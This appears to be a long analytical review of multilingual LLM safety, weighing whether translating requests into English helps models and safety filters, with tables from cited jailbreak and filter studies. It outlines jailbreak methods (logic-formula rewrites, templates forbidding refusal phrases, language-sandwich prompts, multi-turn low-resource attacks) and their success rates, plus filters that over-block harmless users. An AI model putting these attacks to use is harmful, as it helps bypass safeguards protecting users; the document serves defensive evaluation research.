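Attack success can fall substantially when a small model works in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama-3.1-8B on 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in the 375 translated cases (9.3%). With only 75 English requests, the result is compatible with a true English rate of up to about 4%.

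Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, covered ten languages and six models, testing two jailbreaks as well as plain requests. The first, a logic attack, rewrites a request as a logical formula and presents the task to the model as work on formal semantics. The second puts the request in a template that forbids the model from opening with the usual refusal phrases. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that got an unsafe answer in English and in Swahili.

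| Model | Plain, English | Plain, Swahili | Logic, English | Logic, Swahili | Template, English | Template, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.19% | 0.00% | 55.19% | 50.58% | 10.96% | 44.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.38% | 1.54% | 3.46% | 25.58% | 0.19% | 51.35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58% | 36.15% | 63.46% | 20.00% | 99.23% | 81.15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00% | 44.81% | 41.15% | 45.38% | 99.42% | 88.27% |
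| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73% | 34.81% | 76.54% | 42.31% | 82.12% | 89.81% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.65% | 21.73% | 62.88% | 53.85% | 54.04% | 94.04% |

Translating plain requests into English would remove nearly all of the unsafe answers from the four open models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 give almost no unsafe answers to these requests even without translation.

Translation would make four of the six models less safe against the logic attack. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate would roughly triple. Atil and colleagues suggest that models understand the formulas better in languages they know well but haven't learned to refuse them in those languages.

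Among commercial models, the template attack provides the strongest evidence for translation. Claude Sonnet 4 complied with about half of the Swahili requests and almost none of the English ones, apparently because it recognized the trick in English, since its refusals mentioned it. The full pipeline should therefore stop this attack, provided that the translation is faithful enough for the model to recognize the template.

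Atil and colleagues tried two defenses, neither of which involves translation. One is a prompt that makes the model check its own answer for harm. It removed at least 90% of GPT-4o's few unsafe answers to plain HarmBench requests (a second set of harmful prompts) in every language, but was much less reliable on small models. Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe rate on plain Bengali AdvBench requests fell by 17%, from 51.92% to about 43%. A faithful translation into English would have lowered it to 1.73%. For Qwen2.5-7B in English, the prompt raised the unsafe rate from 0.58% to about 9%.

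The other defense is a small classifier that reads the model's answers in the original language. After training on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best version caught 89% of the bad answers that other models gave to plain requests, but only 55% of the answers it flagged were bad. It did better on answers to the two jailbreaks.

*Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a safety prompt instead of writing one. The prompt is a list of numbers placed before the user's text, and training adjusts the numbers until the model refuses harmful requests consistently in English, Danish, Korean, Greek and Irish. The paper compares this prompt with an ordinary written safety prompt on the first 100 AdvBench requests, translated with Google Translate. The figures are successful attacks out of 100.

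| Model | Language | No safety prompt | Written safety prompt | Trained safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | English | 79 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | Irish | 57 | 54 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | English | 95 | 69 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | Irish | 44 | 27 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Irish | 57 | 56 | 14 |

Li and colleagues did not include translation in this comparison, but their English results suggest how it might perform. With faithful translation, successful attacks on Qwen in Irish would fall from 57 to 1, compared with 14 using the trained prompt. For OpenChat with the written prompt, they would fall from 54 to 6. Mistral refused almost nothing in English, so translation without a safety prompt would more than double successful attacks, from 44 to 95.

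The trained prompt also reduced successful attacks on Qwen in two languages not used to train it. Out of 315 MultiJail requests in each language, successes fell from 36 to 16 in Italian and from 26 to 14 in Arabic. But the prompt needs access to the model's internals, and it lowered Mistral's score on a general test of answer quality from 29.55 to 25.21.

The strongest recent models often score the same on English and multilingual safety tests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 a perfect safety score on both its English prompts and its full four-language set. Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from 0.65 in English to 0.53 on the full set, while DeepSeek V3.2 rises slightly, from 0.49 to 0.52. However, results from four languages are weak evidence about Zulu or Javanese, and a perfect score on plain requests would not rule out a gap like Claude Sonnet 4's under the template attack.

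A model can also perform worse in other languages without being more harmful. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two models in English and eleven other languages. One refused 94.0% of harmful requests in English and 74.0% in Turkish. The other refused harmful requests about equally often in every language, but it wrongly refused 6.4% of harmless ones in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Translating prompts into English would block more attacks on the first model, but with the second it would mainly reduce wrongful refusals.

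### How researchers judge the answers

All of these rates depend on how answers are judged to be harmful, which is unusually hard in low-resource languages. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attack that translated 50 harmful requests into low-resource languages and sent them to three models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when measured by a check for refusal phrases, 62.7% by a fine-tuned classifier, and 2.7% by a third judge. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

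This could badly mislead someone testing a translation pipeline. With the refusal-phrase check, translating prompts into English could appear to cut attack success from 96% to almost nothing, even though very few of the original answers would have helped anyone.

A model can also seem safe because it can't understand a request or write a useful answer. When Nawal and colleagues asked their models to summarize each harmful request in English, the four smallest models recovered the goal of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the lower-resource languages. When these models had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, an automated audit classified only 17.9% of their harmless answers as real refusals. Most of the rest were unusable or gave the language as the reason for not helping. Translating the request into English would remove this accidental protection and leave only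 the model's willingness to refuse. Translation may also give an attacker a better answer when the model complies. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reproduced copyrighted song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba.

Many studies translate answers into English before judging them. Zhang, Guo and colleagues used ChatGPT to translate every non-English answer, so answers from two of the three set-ups they compared were translated, while those from the third were already in English. If ChatGPT softened harmful answers or refused to translate them, the judge would have missed some harm in the non-English answers, and the true advantage of answering in English would be larger than the table shows. Garbled translations could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Atil and colleagues judged answers in the original language because this was more accurate in their preliminary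 tests.

Nawal and colleagues scored lower-resource answers both in the original language and in English translation, and the verdicts agreed on 72.4% to 94.7% of them. The disagreements partly cancelled out, so judging the translations changed the commercial models' rate only from 57.4% to 56.3%. Translating answers before judging them therefore seems unlikely to explain a fall from 18.79% to 2.89%, but it could easily explain a difference of a few points, especially in a single language.

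### Machine-translated test prompts

The English rates predict the pipeline's performance only if the translator recovers what the user meant. This is probably easier in tests than in practice, because most test prompts are machine translations from English. Machine-translated Zulu tends to follow the English sentence closely and use standard words and spelling. Zulu speakers writing their own prompts may use slang, local names or a mixture of Zulu and English, all of which are harder to translate.

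Machine translation can also weaken the attack. Marx and Dunaiski tested conversations that spread a harmful request over several messages. Compared with automated runs, involving human translators raised attack success by 28.6% in Xhosa and 30.6% in Zulu. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor machine translation, not better safeguards, explains the lower automated rates in these languages. A machine-translated test may therefore understate attack success both with and without the pipeline, which makes the size of the error in the measured benefit hard to estimate.

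In English, the same conversations succeeded at rates from 52.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 83.6% (GPT-4o mini). Attacks would succeed at about those rates even with a perfect translator.

Translation quality probably matters more in some languages than in others. GPT-4's rates in Bengali were nearly the same on machine-translated AdvBench and human-translated MultiJail, although the requests differed. When Nawal and colleagues kept only the Igbo requests that automated judges had confirmed as faithful, the gap between Igbo and English in how often models fetched the page shrank from 27.5 to 23.3 percentage points. However, the judges were language models, because the researchers could not find suitable native speakers to check the translations.

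Human translation fixes wording errors but does not change what the prompts ask about. MultiJail's prompts were first written in English, so they cover subjects that English-speaking red teams thought of. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares translated prompts with localized ones, which fill templates with real local groups, institutions and events. The translated prompts broke Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals, while Llama failed most often in English. Even the localized prompts come from templates, which people do not usually use when they write.

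None of these tests included an attacker who knew about the translation step and worded requests to get through it, so such an attacker may well exceed the published success rates.

A direct test would start with harmful requests that Zulu or Javanese speakers wrote from scratch. Researchers would send each request to the model unchanged, through the pipeline, and in an English version by a skilled human translator. Native speakers would then judge the answers that users would receive. The difference between the last two conditions would show how much of the predicted protection is lost because of the pipeline's translator. None of the studies above includes that comparison.

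## How well do English safety filters work on translated requests?

In check-only translation, all of the added protection comes from an English safety filter applied to a machine translation. The filter's most important measures are its recall, the share of harmful items it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly blocks.

A provider can't skip the translation and give the original text to an English filter. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares several filters on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages. It uses F1, which averages recall and precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and stays low if either is low. WildGuard, a filter trained on English, scores 93.9 in English, 80.6 in Chinese and 17.3 in Arabic. A perfect translator should bring the Arabic score back to about 93.9, but real translators recover only part of the loss.

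### X-Guard

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a complete filter of this kind, with three modules.

The first is a router that detects the language and sends non-English text to the translator. It also looks for the Sandwich Attack, a prompt that puts a harmful question in one language between harmless questions in others, and has the translator handle such a prompt piece by piece.

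The second module, the translator, is a version of mBART-50, an open model that already translated 49 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that such models had seen little harmful text in training and would translate it badly. They used Google Cloud Translation to translate about 39,000 model answers from two safety datasets into 132 languages, then trained mBART-50 to translate them back into English. The training also added more than 80 languages to the model.

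The third module is a safety model with 3 billion parameters, based on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. It writes a short assessment of the English text, then a label (safe or unsafe), then codes for the kinds of harm involved. The training labels came from other models, and a text was labeled unsafe if at least two of them classified it that way. Upadhayay and Behzadan first trained the model to imitate written assessments, then used reinforcement learning, which added a point for a correct label and subtracted a quarter of a point for a wrong one. An earlier attempt with reinforcement learning alone produced a model that could not reason properly.

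The main test uses 500 answers written by a model with its safety training removed, rather than requests from users. The jury labelled 273 of the answers unsafe and 227 safe. Machine-translating them into 132 languages produced more than 65,000 test items.

X-Guard labelled 97.20% of the English answers correctly and 70.38% of the items across the 132 languages. Outside English, its recall was 65% and its false-positive rate was 23%. The safety model and the 500 answers were the same throughout, so the 27-point drop must come from the translations, either Google's out of English or mBART's back into English.

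| Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English | 97.2% |
| Hindi | 85.0% |
| Turkish | 83.6% |
| Bengali | 74.8% |
| Javanese | 72.6% |
| Swahili | 72.4% |
| Zulu | 70.2% |
| Guarani | 66.2% |
| Scots Gaelic | 62.1% |
| Hmong | 59.4% |
| Yoruba | 59.2% |
| Bambara | 54.4% |
| Manipuri | 53.8% |

A filter that labeled every answer unsafe would score 54.6% on this test, because 273 of the 500 answers are unsafe. X-Guard scores no better than that in Bambara or Manipuri, and only slightly better in Yoruba and Hmong.

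Resource level only partly explains the scores. X-Guard scored 70.4% in French and 70.8% in Spanish, about the same as in Zulu. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. They suspect that training one small translator on 132 languages made it worse at some it could already translate, and by their measures its Spanish translations did get worse with the extra training. They suggest using separate translators for particular languages, and call the system a proof of concept that needs more work before production use.

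### What BLEU shows about the translator

The translation scores in *X-Guard* are mostly BLEU scores. BLEU compares a machine translation with a reference translation by counting the short word sequences they share:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

p₁ is the share of single words in the machine translation that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for pairs of words, and so on up to sequences of four. BP penalizes translations shorter than the reference. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and readers usually struggle to get the gist of a translation that scores below about 20.

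For the languages that mBART-50 already covered, the extra training raised the average BLEU score from 22.56 to 39.72. For the newly added languages, it rose from 3.62 to 19.07. Despite this large improvement, the average translation from a new language is still very poor.

The per-language translation scores deserve little weight. A companion measure, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into its reference, always changes in steps of two thirds of a point, as it would if the reference text for each language were only about 150 words long. The safety accuracies are much more reliable because they are based on 500 answers per language.

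BLEU also measures overlap in wording, but a safety filter needs the translation to preserve harmful meaning. "Burgle a home" shares almost no word sequences with "break into a house", yet a filter should flag both. A translation that gets every word right except "hot-wire" would score well but could let the request past the filter. In one *X-Guard* example, the user writes in Maithili about burning down local government offices. The English translation is inaccurate but still conveys damage to a building, so the safety model labels it unsafe.

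### X-Guard against a filter that reads the original

Upadhayay and Behzadan compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety filter, which reads the original text and officially supports eight languages. The table gives accuracy for X-Guard and the larger, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3.

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.20% | 92.40% |
| Hindi | 84.97% | 72.80% |
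| German | 82.77% | 79.00% |
| Portuguese | 81.56% | 80.20% |
| Thai | 80.96% | 75.00% |
| Italian | 73.09% | 80.40% |
| Spanish | 70.80% | 80.60% |
| French | 70.40% | 87.20% |

X-Guard leads by almost five points in English and loses all of that lead when requests are translated. It is ahead in four of the seven other languages, but its average over the seven is slightly lower (77.8% against 79.3%).

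X-Guard's advantage in English may be overstated. The same jury labelled its training data and the test answers, so X-Guard was trained on the definition of "unsafe" used in the test, while Llama Guard 3 was trained on Meta's. The test answers also resemble the ones that X-Guard and its translator were trained on.

Upadhayay and Behzadan also tested 100 Sandwich Attack prompts, half of them harmful, with questions in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. X-Guard labelled 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B. The 21-point difference is unlikely to be chance, but Llama Guard 3 officially supports none of the five languages, and X-Guard's router was built to recognize this kind of prompt. The test used a single template with the harmful question in the middle, so X-Guard may perform differently on other ways of mixing languages.

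### Toxic comments in 17 languages

Bell and colleagues collected ten datasets covering 17 languages, mostly social media posts and other online comments, in which human annotators had marked the toxic items. People had written the text in each language, and the researchers translated it into English, the direction a real pipeline uses. They combined several translators (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and NLLB) with a range of publicly available toxicity filters.

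They measured most of the results by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A filter of this kind gives each text a score, and the provider picks a threshold above which it blocks. A low threshold gives high recall and many false positives, while a high one gives the reverse. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold produces a curve, and AUC is the area under it:

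AUC = ∫ recall d(false-positive rate)

AUC is the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one. A filter that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Researchers can use AUC to compare filters without choosing thresholds, but they can't tell from it how many harmless users a provider would block at its chosen threshold.

Bell and colleagues compared the best translation pipeline in each language with the best filter that reads the original text. They separated out filters trained on data like the test data, because a filter trained on French social media posts, for example, has an advantage on other French social media posts that it lacks on French video comments. Translation did better than filters without this advantage in 13 of 16 languages, and better than filters with it in 3 of 7. The table shows the AUC for some of the languages,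 ordered by how many documents each has in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text.

| Language | Documents | Original, filter trained on similar data | Original, other filter | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605 million | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| German | 428 million | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Turkish | 89 million | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Arabic | 58 million | none | 0.92 | 0.89 |
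| Ukrainian | 48 million | none | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | 36 million | none | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 21 million | none | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Telugu | 2.8 million | none | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 2.3 million | none | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Amharic | 0.3 million | 0.88 | none | 0.99 |

Translation worked well in the better-resourced languages. It raised the AUC by 0.21 in Ukrainian, and in German and Turkish it beat filters trained on similar data. Most providers have no such filter for most languages, so 13 of 16 is the more relevant of the two counts.

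The result is much weaker evidence about low-resource languages. In the six languages with the fewest documents of the 16 (Hindi, Hebrew, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), the AUC is below 0.5 with or without translation, which is worse than guessing. Four of these (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) count as wins for translation, although a provider could use neither option. Translation wins in 9 of the other 10 languages, but none of those 10 is low-resource.

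Oddly, even the best of many pipelines does worse than guessing. Five of the six languages come from one dataset, so the data may be the cause rather than the translation. For example, the annotators may have used a different definition of abuse from the filters'. If the labels were reversed, the higher score would be the worse one.

That leaves Amharic as the only informative low-resource case, and there translation scored 0.99, compared with 0.88 for a filter trained on similar data. Translation scored higher in Amharic than in any other language, even though the translator had only 8 billion parameters and Amharic has very little web text. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

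The figures for translation are also somewhat optimistic because Bell and colleagues chose the best combination of translator and filter after seeing the results. A provider without labelled data in a language would have to choose in advance. The same filter still performed better on translations than on the original text in 12 of 16 languages, though this comparison also used the best translator for each language.

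### Where translation helps most

Two of Bell and colleagues' findings seem to conflict. When they used the same English filter for all translations and the same multilingual filter for all originals, translating helped more in better-resourced languages. But when they asked Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, to judge whether each text was toxic, it did better on translations than on originals in 6 of 7 low-resource languages, but only narrowly better across all languages.

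The gain from translation is the difference between two scores, and each can fall as resources fall. These invented numbers show how both findings could be true:

| Score | Better-resourced language | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Small multilingual filter, original text | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| English filter, translated text | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| **Gain from translation** | **0.20** | **0.10** |
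| Language model as judge, original text | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Language model as judge, translated text | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| **Gain from translation** | **0.02** | **0.10** |

The small multilingual filter is mediocre in every language, so the gain from translating depends mostly on translation quality and is larger for well-resourced languages. The language model handles well-resourced languages nearly as well as English, so translation adds little there. Translation helps the model more in low-resource languages, where its accuracy drops more than translation quality does.

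In the second test, the same model translated and judged the requests. It must have understood enough of the originals to translate them, but it did not use that understanding well when asked to judge them directly. Aziz and colleagues found a similar gap between recognizing harm and refusing.

The two comparisons also use different measures. The first looks at the size of the change in AUC, while the second counts wins on accuracy, however small. Both probably depend on the six languages in which the filters did worse than guessing. If neither option works on a dataset, the gain from translation will be near zero, which would make translation look less useful in low-resource languages than it is. The explanation above fits the results, but these datasets can't confirm it.

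A traditional English filter applied to translated text beat the language-model judge in 6 of 7 low-resource languages. But the judge was a small model from 2024, and a current large model might well do better.

### Translators that refuse

To count how often Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate, Bell and colleagues used Minos, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is a refusal, and counted outputs scoring above 0.95 as refusals. Human annotators checked a sample of these outputs and found that all the Thai and German ones were real refusals, but only 40% of the Levantine Arabic ones were, so automatic counts can overstate how often a model refuses.

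The fine-tuning that made Llama refuse less often also raised the AUC for toxicity detection in 11 of 17 languages. Most of these gains were in better-resourced languages, and detection got worse in some low-resource ones. A provider that fine-tunes its translator to stop refusals should check that translation quality has not dropped.

Refusals depend on more than the text being translated. *MultiSlav* (2025), a study of translation between Slavic languages and English, reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of ordinary test translations and Google's PaLM-2 for 0.12%. One English sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish but triggered the safety mechanism when the target language was Czech.

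*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) studied the translation of slang-filled posts and found that Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 8% of requests on two datasets when the prompt included translation guidelines. All of the guidelines told the model to preserve profanity, which probably made refusals more likely. This is a problem for providers, because a safety filter needs the profanity kept in the translation.

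Dedicated translation systems mostly avoid refusals. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a project that translated harmful examples into Hindi-like training data, and reports that language models often refuse to translate such text while Google's translation service typically does not. The project ran a safety filter first and sent everything unsafe to Google. This works when the source text is already in English, but a live pipeline can't sort requests this way because its filter needs the translation first. It can instead use a dedicated system for every request, or only when the language model refuses.

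Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" doesn't catch every translator refusal. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual filter whose developers translated harmful English text to make training data. One translator refused in Swahili, and a check for English phrases let the refusal into the data labeled as harmless. The developers then compared each output with a bank of known refusals. Refusals in other languages scored 0.85 to 0.95 for similarity, while genuine translations scored 0.40 to 0.61. They also had to remove translations that got stuck repeating text, a problem that was worst in very low-resource languages. In a live pipeline the translator writes English, so refusals should be easier to recognize, but a weak translator could still get stuck repeating text.

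### Translations that lose the harm

A translator can also produce an English translation that omits the harmful content the filter needs to detect. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents a translation system for 1,600 languages, distinguishes deleted toxicity, where the output is less toxic than the source, from added toxicity, where it is more toxic. It focuses on added toxicity because people who use translations mind it more. For a safety filter, deleted toxicity is the greater concern because it lets harmful requests through, while added toxicity causes false positives.

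Language models can deliberately remove a request's harmful intent when they translate it. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) has a separate label for translations of court material that replace violent or sexual details with vague euphemisms. *HaloGuard 1.0* used a second language model to check each translation and reject any that softened the request, hedged the user's intent or reduced the prompt to a summary. For Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, it found that even frontier models could not reliably tell whether a translation had kept the harmful intent.

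Automatic quality scores such as CometKiwi can't show whether a translated request is still harmful. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of models in five Indian languages, uses CometKiwi to check its harmful prompts but notes this limitation, since the score measures fluency and adequacy. Zhang and colleagues warned their human raters that a grammatical translation can still lose the harmful meaning. A pipeline that blocks low-scoring translations would catch garbled text but could let a fluent mistranslation through.

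The effect of translation on a filter's verdicts depends heavily on the translator and the language. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of image generators, translated prompts back from dialects and ran a moderation tool on both versions. The verdicts matched for 98.9% of pairs. X-Guard's accuracy fell by 27 points after a similar round trip through 132 languages with a much weaker translator. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used a language model to score answers in the original language and in English translation. The scores agreed well in high- and mid-resource languages, but in Zulu the translated answers looked more favourable to restricting rights and got more extreme scores. The test was about political opinions, but it suggests that a judge can reach different verdicts on Zulu text and its English translation.

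*From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) tested models on hateful memes in six languages and concluded that translation is "an unreliable and counterproductive strategy" for moderation because it strips out context the models need. Memes are hard to translate because a few words often carry a joke or local reference that only makes sense with the picture. A plain request for instructions depends much less on such context.

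### Comments, answers and requests

Neither X-Guard's main test nor Bell and colleagues' study measures how well a filter spots harmful requests, which differ from toxic social media posts. A toxic comment insults or threatens someone, often in offensive words, while the question about breaking into a house without the owner noticing contains no offensive words. A filter trained on abusive comments might well score that question as harmless in any language, and might flag a rude but harmless one.

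Harmful requests may be easier to translate than toxic comments. Slurs and taboos often have no direct equivalent in another language, as Bell and colleagues note, but words such as "lock", "poison" and "password" usually do. However, a single mistranslated word can hide a harmful request, as the hot-wiring example shows, while a hateful comment tends to contain several clues that it is hateful.

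X-Guard's main test used answers, which are probably easier for a filter to classify than requests. An answer that explains a crime step by step will still be recognizable after the translator garbles a few sentences, but a one-line request has no other sentences to show its intent. If answers are easier, recall on translated requests would be lower than the 65% that X-Guard achieved on answers. The Sandwich Attack test did use questions, and X-Guard classified 83% correctly, but it covers only 100 prompts in five languages, most of them far better resourced than Zulu.

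With these caveats, miss rates calculated from X-Guard's recall can replace the invented 30% in the earlier formula for check-only translation. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of Zulu requests in 2023, so a filter that misses 35% would leave an attack success rate of about 19%, if the two failures are independent. With X-Guard's English miss rate of 4%, the attack success rate would be about 2%. Poor translation accounts for most of the difference.

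### What a 30% error rate does to harmless users

A filter's accuracy on a test set can be very misleading about how well it will work in a real service. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 was 81% accurate on a large set of multilingual prompts. Almost everything it flagged was harmful (96% precision), but it caught only 58% of the harmful prompts. False positives are even easier to underestimate, because test sets contain a much larger share of harmful items than real traffic does. In X-Guard's main test, 55% of the items are harmful.

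Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its filter misclassifies 30% of both the harmful and the harmless ones. X-Guard's error rate is about 30%, both across 132 languages and in Zulu. The filter would catch 70 of the harmful requests, but it would also block 2,970 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 2.3% of the 3,040 blocked requests would be harmful.

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) | Harmful share of blocked requests |
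|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 30% of the time | 70% | 30% | 70 | 2,970 | 2.3% |
| X-Guard, other languages | 65% | 23% | 65 | 2,277 | 2.8% |
| X-Guard, English | 96% | 1% | 96 | 99 | 49% |

The last row is based on only 227 harmless English answers. X-Guard wrongly flagged two or three of them, so its true false-positive rate could easily be 3%. Even then, it would block about 300 harmless requests, a tenth as many as the filter in the first row.

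The general formula for the last column is

Precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. With 1% of requests harmful and a recall of 65%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.7% before even half of the blocked requests were harmful. At 23%, X-Guard is more than thirty times too high. Speakers of low-resource languages would bear nearly all of this cost, since English speakers would use the same service with a false-positive rate of about 1%.

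If a filter gives a score, raising its threshold blocks fewer harmless requests but also catches fewer harmful ones. A second filter could check everything the first one flags. If it were also wrong 30% of the time, and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, the two together would block 891 harmless requests and catch 49 harmful ones. But two filters given the same bad translation will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

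A provider whose model is safer in English could send flagged requests through the full English pipeline instead of refusing them. The 2,970 people with harmless questions would then get a translated, possibly clumsy answer. The 70 flagged attackers would face the model's English safety training, under which GPT-4 in 2023 gave a harmful answer about 1% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one extra attack per 10,000 requests would succeed. About 16 attacks that the filter missed would succeed either way.

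## Do safety filters that read the original language do better?

A provider can avoid translating requests by using a safety filter that reads many languages. No translator can then garble, soften or refuse a request before it reaches the filter. But the filter has to learn what harmful requests look like in each language, and labelled examples in languages such as Hausa are scarce. Developers therefore mostly machine-translate English safety data and train on the result. This moves translation from request time to training, where developers can discard bad translations.

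### CREST: 13 training languages for 100

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) built a small filter from XLM-R, an open model pretrained on text in 100 languages. They assumed that training a filter in one language also teaches it about similar ones, so they trained theirs in only 13. To choose the 13, they translated MultiJail into all 100 languages, fed the translations to XLM-R, and averaged the numbers it computed for each language. They grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters and picked one or two from each. They then trained the filter on about 30,000 English prompts from the Aegis 2.0 safety dataset and their translations into the other 12 languages.

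A side experiment supports the idea that safety training carries over between related languages. A version of the filter trained only on Hindi scored an average F1 of 86.1 in Sindhi, a related low-resource language, compared with 85.6 for a version trained on Sindhi. In Assamese, the Hindi version came within a point of the one trained on Assamese.

Bansal and Mishra then tested CREST on machine translations of six English test sets into 11 low-resource languages it was not trained on. The table gives F1 scores for the larger version, which has about 0.5 billion parameters. I calculated the last row for a filter that blocks every prompt.

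| Language | Average of six test sets | Aegis 2.0 | JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 82.2 | 74.9 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 79.8 | 68.6 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 80.2 | 75.0 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 78.3 | 71.5 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Any (block everything) | about 90 | about 74 | 66.7 |

A filter that blocked every prompt would beat CREST's high averages, because four of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts. The other two are JBB-Behaviors, which is half harmless, and Aegis 2.0, which is about 41% harmless if its test portion has the same mix as the whole dataset. On these two, CREST's lead over blocking everything is much smaller in Hausa or Thai than in English.

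The Javanese scores suggest that CREST over-blocks in that language. It scored higher in Javanese than in English on three of the four harmful-only test sets, but lower on both mixed sets. A filter that flags more of everything, harmful or not, would produce this pattern.

CREST also did much worse on prompts that did not come from machine translation. Its F1 was 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of harmful questions about regional norms, which corresponds to a recall of about 40%. Bansal and Mishra point to this result as a sign of what machine-translated data leaves out.

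The paper comes closest to testing translation on IndicSafe, a set of prompts in South Asian languages. CREST scored an F1 of 81.8 on the original prompts. WalledGuard, an English-only filter of about the same size, scored about six points higher (88.1) on the English version, and PolyGuard-Qwen, a larger multilingual filter, scored 91.4 on the same English prompts.

It is unclear how much of this lead would remain with a real translator. Bansal and Mishra describe the English prompts as translations, but in their notes on the dataset they say only that they selected its English column. If the dataset's creators wrote the prompts in English first, the six points are the lead with a perfect translator. Bansal and Mishra did not compare CREST with any other filter in the 11 low-resource languages, because most of the other filters do not support those languages.

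They also say that CREST runs more than ten times faster than large filters, but they give no timings, and the claim is not about a translation pipeline.

### HaloGuard: 46 training languages

*HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026) describes a filter trained on many more languages. Its developers at Astroware AI used language models to write prompts for 2,940 narrow topics. They paired harmful topics with harmless ones that share their vocabulary, such as arson with fire investigation. Words like "accelerant" appear in both, so the filter has to learn to recognize intent.

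An early version of the filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm because its developers had translated only the harmful prompts. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The developers then translated both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair into the other languages, which include Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Somali.

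The table shows how often the two released versions, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, wrongly blocked harmless prompts and missed harmful ones.

| Language group | Wrongly blocked (0.8B) | Missed (0.8B) | Wrongly blocked (4B) | Missed (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
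| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The language groups in the table almost certainly cover fewer languages than their names imply. The figures appear to come from PolyGuardPrompts, a public test set in 17 languages, although the developers present them as separate from their results on that test. Both sets of results have the same average F1 scores (86.1 and 88.0), and weighting the groups by their number of PolyGuardPrompts languages reproduces the overall false-positive rates of 23.9% and 19.2%. The only Indic language in PolyGuardPrompts is Hindi and the only Southeast Asian one is Thai, so if the table is a breakdown of that test, its two worst rows cover only those two languages.

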